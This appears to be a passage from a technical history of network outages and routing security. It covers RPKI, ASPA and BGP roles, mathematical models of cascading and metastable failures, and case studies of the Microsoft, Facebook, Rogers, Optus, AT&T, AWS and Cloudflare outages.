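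IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) reports that 70.3% of prefixes were RPKI-valid in September 2026, up from 54.0% a year earlier. By IPv4 addresses, the share was 65.0%, and almost 60% of that year's gain came from China, which went from 3.7% to 83.0%. The United States holds 59% of the addresses still unprotected, according to IPinfo's *RPKI by Country* (2026), and nearly half of those belong to the Department of Defense.

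Signed records have no effect unless other networks reject the routes that violate them, and many now seem to. A typical valid prefix was visible from 596 of the observation points that IPinfo used, and a typical invalid one from two. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of rejection somewhat, because some invalid routes are for small internal blocks that were never meant to spread far. Still, the optimizer's /21s would spread much less easily today than in 2019.

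### Path checks with ASPA

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) is meant to check the part of the path that origin validation does not check. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers. The very largest networks, which have no providers, publish a list containing only the number 0. *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure.

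When a route arrives from a customer or a peer, every step from the origin onward should go from a customer up to its provider. The router looks up each step. If a network has published a list of its providers and the next network is not on it, the path is invalid. If a network has published no list, the router cannot check that step. The result is then "unknown" unless another step is provably wrong, and the router should treat an unknown route as if it were valid.

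A route that arrives from a provider may go up, cross from one peer to another, and come down again. The router finds the longest possible climb from the origin and the longest possible descent to itself, counting a step as possible unless a published list rules it out. If *N* is the number of networks in the path, *u* the number in the climb and *d* the number in the descent, the path is invalid when *u* + *d* < *N*. The climb and descent then leave a gap between them, which indicates a leak.

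In June 2019 Verizon received the leaked routes from Allegheny, a customer, so every step should have gone up. These were the steps:

1. Cloudflare to Level 3. This is correct, because Level 3 was Cloudflare's provider.
2. Level 3 to DQE. This is wrong, because Level 3 was one of the largest networks and had no providers.
3. DQE to Allegheny. This is wrong too, because Allegheny was DQE's customer.

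With complete records, Verizon would have rejected the route at the second step. The records of November 2026 would give a mixed result. According to *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026), Lumen, the successor to Level 3, publishes no list of its providers. Unless DQE published one, Verizon would count the path through Level 3 as unknown and accept it. Cogent does publish a list, showing that it has no providers, so Verizon could reject any leaked path through Cogent. But of the 22 different paths in Levy's data, 20 ran through Level 3 and two through Cogent.

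When Lumen received the route from Cloudflare in January 2026, it had only one step to check, from Meta to Cloudflare. If Meta had published a list of its providers, Cloudflare would not have been on it, and Lumen could have rejected the route. Without that list, the route would have passed the check, whatever Cloudflare itself had published.

ASPA has limits even where every network publishes its records. Azimov and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot stop a network from starting a leak, because a router checks the routes it receives. ASPA only helps the neighbors refuse the leak. Zhang and Herdes point out in *ASPA* that a provider can also deceive its own customers by inventing a link to another network, because the records list providers and not peers.

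*RPKI's 2025 Year in Review* (Snijders, 2026) reports that the number of networks with a published list rose from 87 to 556 during 2025. By November 16, 2026, Zhang counted 4,136, about 5% of all networks. Which networks publish lists matters more than how many do, since a list from Cogent affects paths to most of the internet, while 53 of the 70 networks that declare no providers appear in no observed path. Nine of the 15 networks that others most often name as their provider had not published a list. A network that publishes a list does not necessarily check other networks' lists. The procedure was still a draft in the autumn of 2026, and router support was limited.

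### BGP roles

The check best suited to preventing Cloudflare's mistake runs inside the network that would otherwise make it. *RFC 9234*, a 2022 standard from the IETF, the body that develops internet protocols, lets an operator tell the router whether each neighbor is a customer, a provider or a peer. If both sides declare a role and the roles are incompatible, the routers do not open a session.

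The router then marks routes that may only travel downward. The mark, called "Only to Customer", goes on when a network sends a route to a customer or peer. If the sender did not add it, the receiver does. Two rules follow:

- A router never sends a marked route to a provider or peer.
- A router rejects a marked route that comes from a customer. It also rejects one from a peer, unless the mark contains that peer's own number.

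If Cloudflare had configured roles on its Miami router and on the routers that received Meta's routes before January 2026, the receiving routers would have marked those routes as coming from a peer. The Miami router would then not have announced them to Lumen, even if its export policy allowed it. Cloudflare had not yet configured the roles at that time, but it had begun a gradual deployment by August.

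Roles would also have stopped the 2019 leak, even if only Allegheny had used them. Its router would have marked the routes when they arrived from DQE, its provider, and refused to send them to Verizon. If Allegheny had ignored the standard, DQE and Verizon could have stopped the leak together, with DQE marking the routes and Verizon rejecting them. But roles don't stop a hijack like Pakistan Telecom's, because a network that falsely claims to be the origin creates a new route, which has no mark.

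Few networks use roles so far. Over three months in 2026, Herdes and colleagues saw 67 of Cloudflare's thousands of peers add the mark. That count excludes networks that do not connect to Cloudflare, but a search of public data found only 36 likely users. One obstacle is limited router support. In August 2026, Juniper routers supported the standard and Cisco planned to add support in a coming release, while Arista, Nokia and Huawei offered none. Operators also have to restart their BGP sessions to apply roles, so they need maintenance windows.

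The mark was also often lost along the way. Herdes and colleagues sent out marked test routes and found that 33.1% of the distinct IPv4 paths had lost the mark by the time they reached an observer. Almost all of those paths crossed one of two large networks, Arelion and GTT, which had both been deleting the mark as a precaution. In the past, a malformed attribute on a route could make distant routers close their sessions, so some operators strip any attribute their equipment does not recognize. Deleting the mark, however, disabled a defense against the spread of wrong routes. Arelion began preserving the mark soon after Cloudflare contacted it, but GTT was still removing it in August 2026.

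## 2002 to 2026: models of how failures spread

A wrong route spreads because routers pass it on, even when none is short of capacity. Many other failures spread because machines become overloaded or because one network depends on another. Since 2002, researchers have used three main kinds of mathematical model to describe these failures. All three simplify heavily, but they help explain why a network can lose a tenth of its equipment without trouble and then collapse after losing slightly more.

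### Load redistribution

In 2002 Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai published an influential model of overload in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*. Their network consists of nodes joined by links, and every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path. A node's load is the number of these paths that run through it, and its capacity is somewhat larger than its normal load:

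capacity = (1 + *a*) × normal load

The number *a* is the safety margin. If *a* is 0.25, each node can carry 25% more traffic than usual. When a node fails, its traffic takes new paths, and any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too. This repeats until no remaining node is overloaded.

When a router fails, the extra load doesn't always fall on the nearest machines. In a ring of five routers, A to E, each router normally relays traffic for one pair, its two neighbors. If A fails, the ring becomes a line, B–C–D–E. C and D now relay traffic for two pairs each, while B and E, which were next to A, relay nothing. Unless C and D can carry double their normal relay traffic, they fail too and leave B and E with no connection.

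Motter and Lai found that the damage depends on which node fails first. If a few nodes carry most of the traffic, losing one of the busiest can break up much of the network, while losing one at random usually does little.

A pool of identical servers is simpler, because any server can take any request. Suppose 100 servers run at 80% of capacity, which gives a margin of 0.25. If 14 go out of service, the other 86 run at 80/0.86, or 93%. If traffic then rises by 10%, the load reaches 102% of their capacity. Neither change would have caused an overload alone, since 10% more traffic on all 100 servers would have raised the load to 88%. The 80% and the 10% are illustrative.

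In general, if a fraction *f* of the servers is missing and traffic has grown by a fraction *g*, the pool is overloaded when:

(1 + *g*)/(1 − *f*) > 1 + *a*

In the example, the left side is 1.1/0.86, or about 1.28, and the right side is 1.25. The overload then grows quickly as servers fail. The work would keep 88 servers fully busy, so with 85 left, each faces 104% of its capacity, and with 50 left, 176%.

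The main weakness of the model is its assumption that an overloaded node fails completely while the traffic stays the same. A router with too much traffic usually drops some packets and forwards the rest, and most internet programs send data more slowly when packets go missing. Internet traffic also doesn't always take the shortest path, because BGP routes depend on business relationships. Power grids raise a similar problem. In 2010, Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack compared simple network measures with a model of how electricity flows, and found that the measures could be misleading about which parts of a grid were vulnerable.

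### The Microsoft outage of November 12 and 13, 2026

Server pools fit the model's assumptions better, and Microsoft's outage in November 2026 closely matched the model at first. The outage began in the company's networking gateway, the servers that connect users to the email service Exchange Online and many other Microsoft 365 services.

Microsoft published its final report on November 20. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) notes that it replaces the preliminary report of November 15, and some details changed. The preliminary account blamed an unrelated fault for the missing 14% of gateway capacity, but according to the final report it was out of service for planned maintenance. The final report also applies the figure of more than 80% unresponsive servers to North America, not to the whole world. The sequence, in UTC, was as follows:

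- July: Microsoft begins rolling out the defective software change to the gateway servers.
- November 12, 01:07: A routing problem in the eastern United States makes connections to Teams time out. Software automatically moves Teams traffic to the gateway that Exchange Online uses.
- 16:20: North American traffic is at its peak, and gateway servers start to become unresponsive.
- 19:20: Engineers establish that the problem is missing servers and not a surge in traffic.
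- November 13, 07:20: They begin installing a fix.
- 16:10: The disruption ends, almost 24 hours after it began.

The defect involved a lock, which lets only one part of a program use a piece of data at a time. If many processor cores need the same lock, they must wait for one another. Under heavy load, the waiting requests piled up until the servers ran out of processor time and memory. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), citing a statement by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, reports that the problem was worse on machines with more cores and that Microsoft had mostly tested older machines with fewer cores.

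When North America had no capacity left, Microsoft's traffic management software sent the requests to other regions, which spread the overload. Moving traffic away from failed servers is the right response when a single machine breaks, but not in this case. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports this sequence from the final report.

Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026), a Japanese article on Lamanna's statement, describes a gateway of thousands of capacity units, divided by region so that a cascade in one region could not spread to the others and cause a worldwide failure. A separate problem disabled that barrier. Microsoft had not yet explained this problem when it issued its preliminary report, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

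The load model probably would not have predicted the outage, because nobody knew that the defect had lowered the real capacity of the newer servers. Anyone who had put the servers' intended capacity into the formula would have concluded that the margin was large enough. Microsoft (2026) stated that the missing capacity, the extra Teams traffic and the peak demand were together within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

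The model also helps explain why engineers needed three hours to identify the kind of problem they had. A surviving server gets more requests both when users send more and when other servers drop out, and engineers can tell the two cases apart only by counting the working machines. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives the time of the diagnosis but not the evidence behind it. Internal memos described in The Korea Times' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) suggest one reason for the delay. Diagnostic data was scattered across several tracking systems, and the responders exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats.

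Ten months earlier, in January 2026, Microsoft had a smaller outage with some of the same contributing factors. In a preliminary explanation reposted by the reseller Excel Micro (2026), the company said the outage occurred because North American equipment was under high load while maintenance had reduced its capacity.

Microsoft now plans to divide its capacity more strictly. IT之家's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026), a Chinese article on the final report, says that by the end of 2026, Teams traffic that has to move should stay within the affected region, and by March 2027 the gateway should have separate pools for different services. Separate pools limit how far an overload can spread, but they leave less spare capacity to share. If servers run at 80% load, losing two from a pool of 100 raises the load on the rest to about 82%, while losing two from a pool of ten raises it to 100%.

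### Interdependent networks

The load model concerns one network, but phone networks need electricity, and power companies need communications to control their equipment. In 2010 Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modeled this mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. Their example was the Italian blackout of September 2003. By their account, the loss of power stations shut down parts of a communication network, which led to the loss of more power stations.

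The model has two networks, A and B, with equal numbers of nodes and random links inside each. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster, the largest connected group in its own network.

Some nodes in A fail at random. Their partners in B fail with them, which cuts other nodes in B off from B's main cluster. Those nodes stop working, and so do their partners in A. The failures continue back and forth until they stop spreading or destroy both networks.

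Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the first failure, *k* the average number of links per node, and *P* the share of all nodes still working at the end. A node has on average *kP* links to working nodes, and in a large random network the chance that it has none is e^(−*kP*). For one network alone, this gives:

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))

In the paired networks a node needs a connection to the main cluster in A and its partner needs one in B, so the condition applies twice:

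*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

The first equation has a solution above zero only if *p* is greater than 1/*k*, and the second only if *p* is at least 2.4554/*k*. With four links per node, a single network collapses when fewer than 25% of its nodes survive the first failure, compared with about 61% for a dependent pair.

Solving the equations for *k* = 4 gives these results:

| Nodes surviving the first failure | Still working at the end, one network | Still working at the end, dependent pair |
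|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 26% | 2% | 0% |

The working cluster in the single network shrinks gradually to nothing, while the pair's drops from more than a third of the nodes to none when the first failure removes another 1% of the nodes. The square in the second equation causes the sudden drop. When *P* is small, 1 − e^(−*kP*) is close to *kP*. In one network, halving the working cluster therefore roughly halves the share of nodes that can connect to it, so a very small cluster can survive. In the pair, halving the cluster cuts the share of nodes that meet both conditions to about a quarter, so a cluster can survive only if it contains at least 1.2564/*k* of the nodes, or 31% when *k* is 4.

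The collapse can also slow down and appear to be stopping well before it ends. If 61% of the nodes survive the first failure, A's main cluster falls to 54% of its original nodes, and B's then falls to 45%. As the damage passes back and forth, the clusters shrink to 41%, 39%, 37% and 36%. Each loss is smaller than the one before, but the process has no level at which it can settle, so after many more rounds the losses grow again until nothing is left.

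How well these models apply to real infrastructure is disputed, including for the 2003 Italian blackout. The European grid operators' investigation traced the blackout to the loss of overloaded power lines between Switzerland and Italy. Communication equipment certainly lost power, but the case is weaker evidence that communication failures damaged the power grid.

Random links are another problem, because cables and power lines mostly connect nearby places. In 2011 Seung-Woo Son, Peter Grassberger and Maya Paczuski studied dependent networks laid out on a grid and found that they failed gradually, even though every node depended on a partner. Two years later Amir Bashan and colleagues found that even a small share of dependent nodes could make grid-like networks collapse abruptly. The location of the partners accounts for much of the difference. In Son's model a node and its partner are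 in the same place, so damage in one network lands where the other is already damaged. In Bashan's model the partner may be anywhere, so a local failure in one network causes failures throughout the other.

The strict one-to-one dependence is also unrealistic. A phone mast may have a backup battery or a good clock of its own. Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin let only some of the nodes depend on the other network, and found that the collapse becomes gradual when that share is small enough. In a model by Jia Shao and colleagues, a node can have several supporting nodes and needs only one of them to work. If two supporting nodes each have a 30% chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is only 9%. The two cut cables in Dallas in 2025 are a reason not to assume that failures are unrelated.

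Some later studies question whether more dependence is always worse. Charles Brummitt, Raissa D'Souza and Elizabeth Leicht found in 2012 that a few connections between two networks can reduce the largest cascades, because each network can pass some of its load to the other, but too many connections make cascades worse. In 2017 Mert Korkali and colleagues compared the simple model with more realistic models of a power grid and the communication system that controls it. In all but the most extreme case, closer coupling made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could use the communication system to limit a cascade. The simple model leaves out this benefit and includes only the harm from communication failures.

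### Metastable failures and retry storms

Neither model explains why an overload sometimes continues after its cause has gone. Nathan Bronson and colleagues described this behavior in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* in 2021, drawing on experience at Facebook. In a metastable failure, a trigger such as a short interruption pushes a system into overload, and the system's own reaction keeps it there, so removing the trigger isn't enough to restore it.

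Retry storms are a common cause of cascading failures. When a program gets no answer to a request, it usually resends the request. This works well if one message got lost, but if the server is already overloaded, the retries add to its load.

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and users send 800 new ones each second. If a user's program gets no answer within one second, it resends the request, up to three times, so one request can become four. The server handles requests in the order they arrive, and its queue holds up to 5,000.

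1. The server freezes. In the first second 800 requests arrive. In the next second 1,600 arrive, half of them retries, and in the third 2,400. The waiting line now holds 4,800 requests.
2. The server starts working again at full speed, but it needs almost five seconds to reach a request at the back of the line. The program that sent it gave up after one second.
3. Every answer now comes too late, so every program uses all its retries. The server receives 4 × 800, or 3,200, requests a second. It processes 1,000 of them, none of which helps anyone, and turns the rest away.

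A three-second interruption has caused an outage that will not end on its own. The server is undamaged and running at full capacity, so a monitoring system that measures only its load might show nothing wrong.

The waiting line matters as much as the retries, because the storm lasts only while the server spends capacity on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. If the server could discard those requests without using any capacity, it could answer 1,000 others a second, more than the 800 new ones, and would recover by itself.

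If *C* is the server's capacity and *r* the number of retries allowed, a stuck server can recover only when the number of new requests per second falls below:

*C*/(1 + *r*)

In the example, the limit is 1,000/4, or 250. Below 250 new requests a second, the server recovers from any short interruption. Above 1,000, it is overloaded even without an interruption. In between, it runs well until something disturbs it, and then stays down. Bronson and colleagues call this range the vulnerable state. Many systems operate in it deliberately, because staying below 250 would leave three quarters of the server's capacity idle.

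To end the storm, operators have to turn users away. If they cut new requests to 100 a second, at most 400 attempts arrive each second, and the line shrinks by 600 a second. After about seven seconds, the wait falls below one second and answers arrive in time again. Operators can then readmit the other users, preferably gradually.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Lexiang Huang and colleagues used public incident reports to identify 22 such failures at 11 organizations, from small companies to the largest cloud providers. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over about a decade were metastable. Retries helped sustain more than half of the 22 failures. Engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configuration changes, triggered more of them than surges in traffic did. Operators usually had to reduce the load to recover.

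The survey covers only incidents that companies chose to describe publicly and in enough detail, so it can't establish how common these failures are among all outages. It shows that retries are only one of several mechanisms. Some systems get slower under load, which has the same effect as adding work. Huang and colleagues describe a case at Twitter in which longer queues of requests filled the servers' memory. The servers then spent more time clearing memory and less time answering requests, so the queues grew even longer.

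Microsoft's outage became something similar after the first two hours. Engineers restarted servers, but the waiting requests arrived all at once and made the servers unresponsive again, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Email was still down when the fix began at 07:20 UTC (2:20 a.m. in New York), many hours after North American office traffic had peaked.

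The defect remained in the software until engineers removed it, so this was not a pure case. The load and the defect together kept the servers down after the peak had passed, and a restart alone could not help. Without the defect, the servers might have coped with the backlog. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the patch, restart it again and return it to the pool. They worked in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe.

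Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered sooner because they could switch to Microsoft's second gateway system. Exchange Online is too large to switch. Its planned repairs include protection for servers that are just coming back online. According to The Korea Times, the memos reviewed by Reuters also mention load shedding, in which a system refuses some requests so that it can answer the rest. Microsoft wants to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour.

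### Which networks the models fit

The load redistribution model fits systems in which working machines automatically take over the load of failed ones, such as server pools. It also fits power grids if the model represents electricity properly. It fits internet routing less well, since a congested router normally keeps running. The interdependence model suits questions about separate systems that depend on each other, such as phone and electricity networks, as long as the modeler knows what depends on what and how long the backups last. The metastable failure model fits services whose users or devices reconnect and retry on their own, which includes most cloud services and mobile networks.

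The metastable model also describes some failures much older than the term. In 1980, ARPANET's updates kept circulating after the faulty machine was off the network, and in 1990, AT&T's switches kept resetting one another long after the first one had recovered. A model based only on call volume would not have predicted the AT&T failure. None of the three models describes how route leaks spread, although load redistribution may describe the congestion that follows.

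No model of these three kinds appears to have predicted a particular communication outage. The formulas are simple, but operators rarely have the data they need to use them. Microsoft didn't know the true capacity of its gateway servers, and planners may not know that a backup line shares a duct with the main one.

Warning that a system is vulnerable is more realistic than forecasting when it will fail. In the retry example, an operator can calculate the limit of 250 requests from settings known in advance. Huang and colleagues reproduced several types of metastable failure in test systems, which shows that engineers can cause these failures deliberately and measure how large a disturbance a system can survive. The results are only reliable if the test closely resembles the real system. Microsoft also load-tested its gateway change, but with different traffic and on machines less prone to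 the defect.

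## 2021 to 2026: automation that disconnected whole networks

Self-isolation, in which a device disconnects itself from the network when something looks wrong, made the 1980 ARPANET outage worse. It makes sense when a single device is faulty, because the rest of the network can keep working without it. But each device relies on its own measurements, which often look the same whether the fault is local or network-wide. If the fault is network-wide and every device follows the same rule, they all disconnect together.

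Between 2021 and 2024, systems that automatically disconnected themselves as a protective measure contributed to national or worldwide outages at Facebook, the Australian operator Optus and AT&T's mobile network. In the same period, Canada's Rogers lost its network partly because its routers lacked this protection. Amazon and Cloudflare later had outages because cleanup jobs deleted records that were still in use.

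### Facebook, October 4, 2021

A private backbone of fiber-optic cables links Facebook's data centers, and smaller sites connect the backbone to the public internet. When someone opens the app, the request goes to the nearest small site, then over the backbone to a large data center that holds the data.

During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the available capacity of Facebook's backbone took down every connection in it. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that an audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

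The small sites then made the outage worse. They run Facebook's servers for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as facebook.com into numeric addresses. Each site announces the addresses of its DNS servers through BGP, and withdraws the announcement if the servers cannot reach the data centers. This works well when only a few sites lose contact, because users' requests go to the next closest site, according to the network monitoring company ThousandEyes. On October 4 every site lost contact at once and withdrew its announcement, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

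Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* recounts that the outage looked at first like a DNS failure to outside observers. Facebook's apps could not have loaded anything without the backbone, even if the routes to its DNS servers had not been withdrawn. The withdrawals made the outage harder to end, because many of the tools that Facebook's engineers used to investigate problems depended on DNS.

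The engineers also lost both their normal and out-of-band access to the data centers. Facebook did not explain why the out-of-band access, which ThousandEyes suspected did not exist, failed at the same time as the main network.

Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centers, but its own security measures delayed them because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. Once the backbone was working, the company restored its services gradually, because power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of demand could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Staff had practiced for the loss of an entire region, but never for the loss of the whole backbone.

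The outage lasted more than five hours, according to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*. It did not directly affect emergency calls, which travel over phone networks. Facebook has not published the command or the bug, and told Communications of the ACM that it had nothing to add to its post.

### Rogers, July 8, 2022

Rogers ran its mobile, home phone and internet services over one core network. In July 2022 the company was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade of that core. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecom regulator, reconstructs that month's outage.

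At 4:43 a.m. Eastern time, staff cleaning up the configuration deleted a filter from a distribution router, one of the routers that connect customers' local networks to the core. The filter had controlled which BGP routes the router copied into OSPF, the protocol Rogers's own routers used to share routes with one another. Without it, the distribution routers copied the full internet routing table into OSPF and sent it to the core.

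Core equipment began failing within two minutes. By 4:58 the flood of routes had exceeded the memory of every core router, and more than 12 million customers lost service. The core routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept, so they kept processing routes until they crashed. Xona Partners concluded that a limit could have prevented the failure.

Other software had already weakened the checks on the change. Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk algorithm gave weight to earlier successes. After five phases without trouble, the algorithm rated the sixth as low risk, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from senior managers. The earlier successes were little evidence that deleting this filter was safe, and industry practice would have treated the deletion as high risk regardless.

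Rogers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. Its engineers lost remote access when the core network failed, and its operations center had no backup connection from another company. Staff took just over two hours to reach the center. Almost five hours into the outage, Rogers was sending other operators' SIM cards to remote sites so that its technicians could talk to one another.

At first, the engineers also lacked error logs from the crashed routers. Rogers had made several changes that night, so it was hard to tell which one to reverse. Technicians initially focused on the crashed core routers rather than the distribution routers that were flooding them. At 6:00 a.m. Rogers's chief technology officer had warned his counterparts at Bell and Telus about possible cyberattacks.

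Once the engineers knew the cause, Rogers restored service gradually. It limited how quickly phones could register on the network, a precaution it had learned from an outage in April 2021. It had restored service by 7:00 the next morning, about 26 hours after the deletion.

Emergency calls failed because Rogers's towers kept transmitting after the network core behind them had failed. A phone that finds no signal from its own operator can usually call 911 over a competitor's network, but many phones stayed connected to Rogers's towers. Some calls succeeded over older 2G and 3G equipment when the core came back briefly. Some newer phones also switched to another network when a 911 call could not go through on Rogers's. The published review redacts the number of calls that got through.

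Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that run the 911 networks. It never told customers that they might reach another network by removing their SIM card. Public emergency alerts could not reach Rogers's mobile customers until the afternoon of July 9.

### Optus, November 8, 2023

Optus's routers did have a limit on routing information, and it caused a national outage.

At about 4:05 a.m., Optus's parent company Singtel was carrying out a planned software upgrade at its international exchange, where Optus received routes from other networks. One link was unavailable during the work, so the routes arrived through another, which Optus had configured differently. Many routing changes then spread through the network. About 90 routers exceeded their preset limits and disconnected from the core.

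The limits were default settings, according to iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. Optus's chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, told a Senate inquiry that the company's team had not known about this failsafe. Optus had also not identified the simultaneous shutdown of all 90 routers as a risk. The Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage* gives the inquiry's account.

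The companies publicly disagreed about the cause. Optus first pointed to the routing changes it had received after the upgrade. Singtel replied that its upgrade was not the root cause, and Cisco, which made the routers, said they had "performed as configured". These statements are compatible, because the upgrade set off the event but Optus's own configuration let the changes spread and left the limits in place. Optus's head of networks, Lambo Kanagaratnam, acknowledged that the company's defenses had not worked as they should.

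The disconnections themselves were a common-mode failure, not a cascade, because each router reached its limit independently. Optus had several layers of backup, but they all needed these routers to work, according to iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*.

Self-isolation also slowed recovery, because devices that disconnect automatically often don't reconnect automatically. According to the Internet Society, for example, when a router closes a connection because of a prefix limit, the connection normally stays down until someone resets it by hand. Optus had to reboot around 100 devices at 14 locations, and began at 10:30 a.m., almost six and a half hours after the failure. Home internet service started to return within eight minutes, and Optus declared the outage over at 4 p.m.

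The outage affected about 10.2 million subscribers. Melbourne's trains stopped for an hour because drivers could not talk to the control center. Optus first told the Senate that 229 calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, had failed, but in January 2024 it raised the figure to at least 2,697. The telecom regulator, ACMA, later found that 2,145 people had been unable to reach the service and that Optus had failed to make 369 required welfare checks on people who had tried to call (*Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage*, 2024).

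The Triple Zero service worked normally throughout. As in Canada, the problem was towers that kept transmitting after losing their connection to the core. Optus's 4G and 5G towers had automatically stopped transmitting, which encouraged phones to look for another network. Some 3G towers had not, and phones within their range stayed connected to them. The Australian Government attributed most of the failed emergency calls to these towers. Although self-isolation had disconnected the core, automatically shutting down the remaining 3G towers would have helped people reach Triple Zero through other networks.

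Optus had another emergency-call failure in September 2025, after a firewall upgrade. It lasted almost 14 hours, and only 150 calls got through although 605 people tried to reach Triple Zero, according to ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage*. Reuters linked two deaths to the outage (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025). An inquiry found at least ten mistakes in the upgrade, so this failure had more to do with how people carried out and monitored the work than with a safety routine.

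### AT&T, February 22, 2024

AT&T's protect mode disconnected far more devices than Optus's routers did. The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) traces the outage to one piece of equipment that an employee had configured incorrectly. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the work, but nobody did. At 2:42 a.m. Central time, another employee put the equipment into service.

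The next equipment in line lacked the controls to contain the error and passed it further into the network. Protect mode then cut the towers off from the systems that handled calls and 5G data. By 2:45, three minutes after the change, all of AT&T's mobile customers had lost voice and 5G service.

AT&T reversed the change in about two hours, but full recovery took more than 12 hours. As soon as protect mode ended, more than 125 million devices tried to register again. Even if they had spread their attempts evenly over an hour, the network would have received about 35,000 a second. The registration systems could not keep up, and engineers had to block access to some of them and restart others. The number of registered devices did not return to normal until 12:30 p.m., and some calls kept failing after that.

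As in the retry storms described in the previous section, the recovery itself created the load. Rogers had avoided the problem by limiting registrations from the start.

The AT&T outage blocked more than 25,000 calls to 911. Phones without normal service go into "SOS mode", which usually still allows emergency calls. This worked for AT&T customers whose phones found another company's tower, but phones that connected to an AT&T tower could not reach 911. Congestion also blocked some emergency calls well into the afternoon.

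AT&T gave priority to FirstNet, its service for police, firefighters and other emergency workers, and restored FirstNet's infrastructure by 5:00 a.m. It did not notify FirstNet customers of the outage until 5:53 a.m.

The FCC criticized AT&T for being unprepared for the mass reconnection after protect mode shut down the network. It did not say that AT&T should have done without protect mode, which was meant to keep the error from spreading to other systems. The report does not estimate how much damage protect mode prevented, so it is hard to judge whether a complete shutdown was better than the alternative. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024) adds that AT&T could probably have prevented or limited the outage by following recommendations that were already at least about a decade old.

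### Amazon and Cloudflare: cleanup jobs that deleted live records

The October 2025 failure of Amazon's DynamoDB database began with the software that manages its DNS records. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had split this software into separate components to make it more reliable. A component called the DNS Planner monitors the servers and draws up plans for where the service's name should point. Others, called DNS Enactors, put the plans into effect. Resiliency Architect, a website about outages, outlines how two Enactors interfered with each other:

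1. One Enactor was unusually slow in applying a plan.
2. Meanwhile, another finished applying a newer plan and started a cleanup of old ones.
3. The slow Enactor then applied its outdated plan to DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia.
4. The cleanup deleted that plan because it was old, which left the address with an empty DNS record.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first. Neither Enactor's actions would have been harmful alone. The automation could not repair the empty record. Programs already connected to DynamoDB could keep using it, but new connections failed.

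Engineers restored it by hand at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure, according to *AWS DynamoDB US-East-1 Outage Explained* (Bellew, 2025). Programs could reach the database again within about 15 minutes. But other Amazon services had depended on the database, including the one that launches new rented servers (InfoQ, 2025). A system that manages those servers was now so congested that it stopped making progress. Engineers restarted parts of it at 4:14, and it recovered at 5:28. Network problems continued until mid-morning.

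Cloudflare's outage of February 20, 2026 was simpler. Some customers have Cloudflare announce their address blocks, and Cloudflare has to remove them when those customers leave the service. Staff had been doing this by hand, so the company wrote a program to automate it, as part of a campaign to make changes safer after earlier outages.

The program was supposed to ask a database for the prefixes awaiting deletion. It included the name of the right filter, "pending_delete", but gave it no value. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, published the code, which amounts to this:

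```
Request:  list prefixes, pending_delete = (nothing)

Server:   if pending_delete has a value,
            return only the prefixes awaiting deletion
          otherwise,
            return all prefixes
```

The server returned every customer prefix, and the program began deleting them. Cloudflare had tested what happens when a customer removes a prefix, but not when this program acts on its own. The test data was also not realistic enough to reveal the mistake.

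The program started deleting prefixes at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped it at 18:46, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes. Some customers could restore service from 19:19 by re-announcing their prefixes through Cloudflare's website, and engineers restored most of the rest about an hour later. Around 300 prefixes took longer because the program had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services. Engineers had to resend those settings to every machine in the network, and finished at 23:03. Cloudflare gives the duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but the start and end times in its timeline are 5 hours and 7 minutes apart.

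Neither company runs a public phone network, so emergency calls did not directly depend on these services.

### Verizon, January 14, 2026

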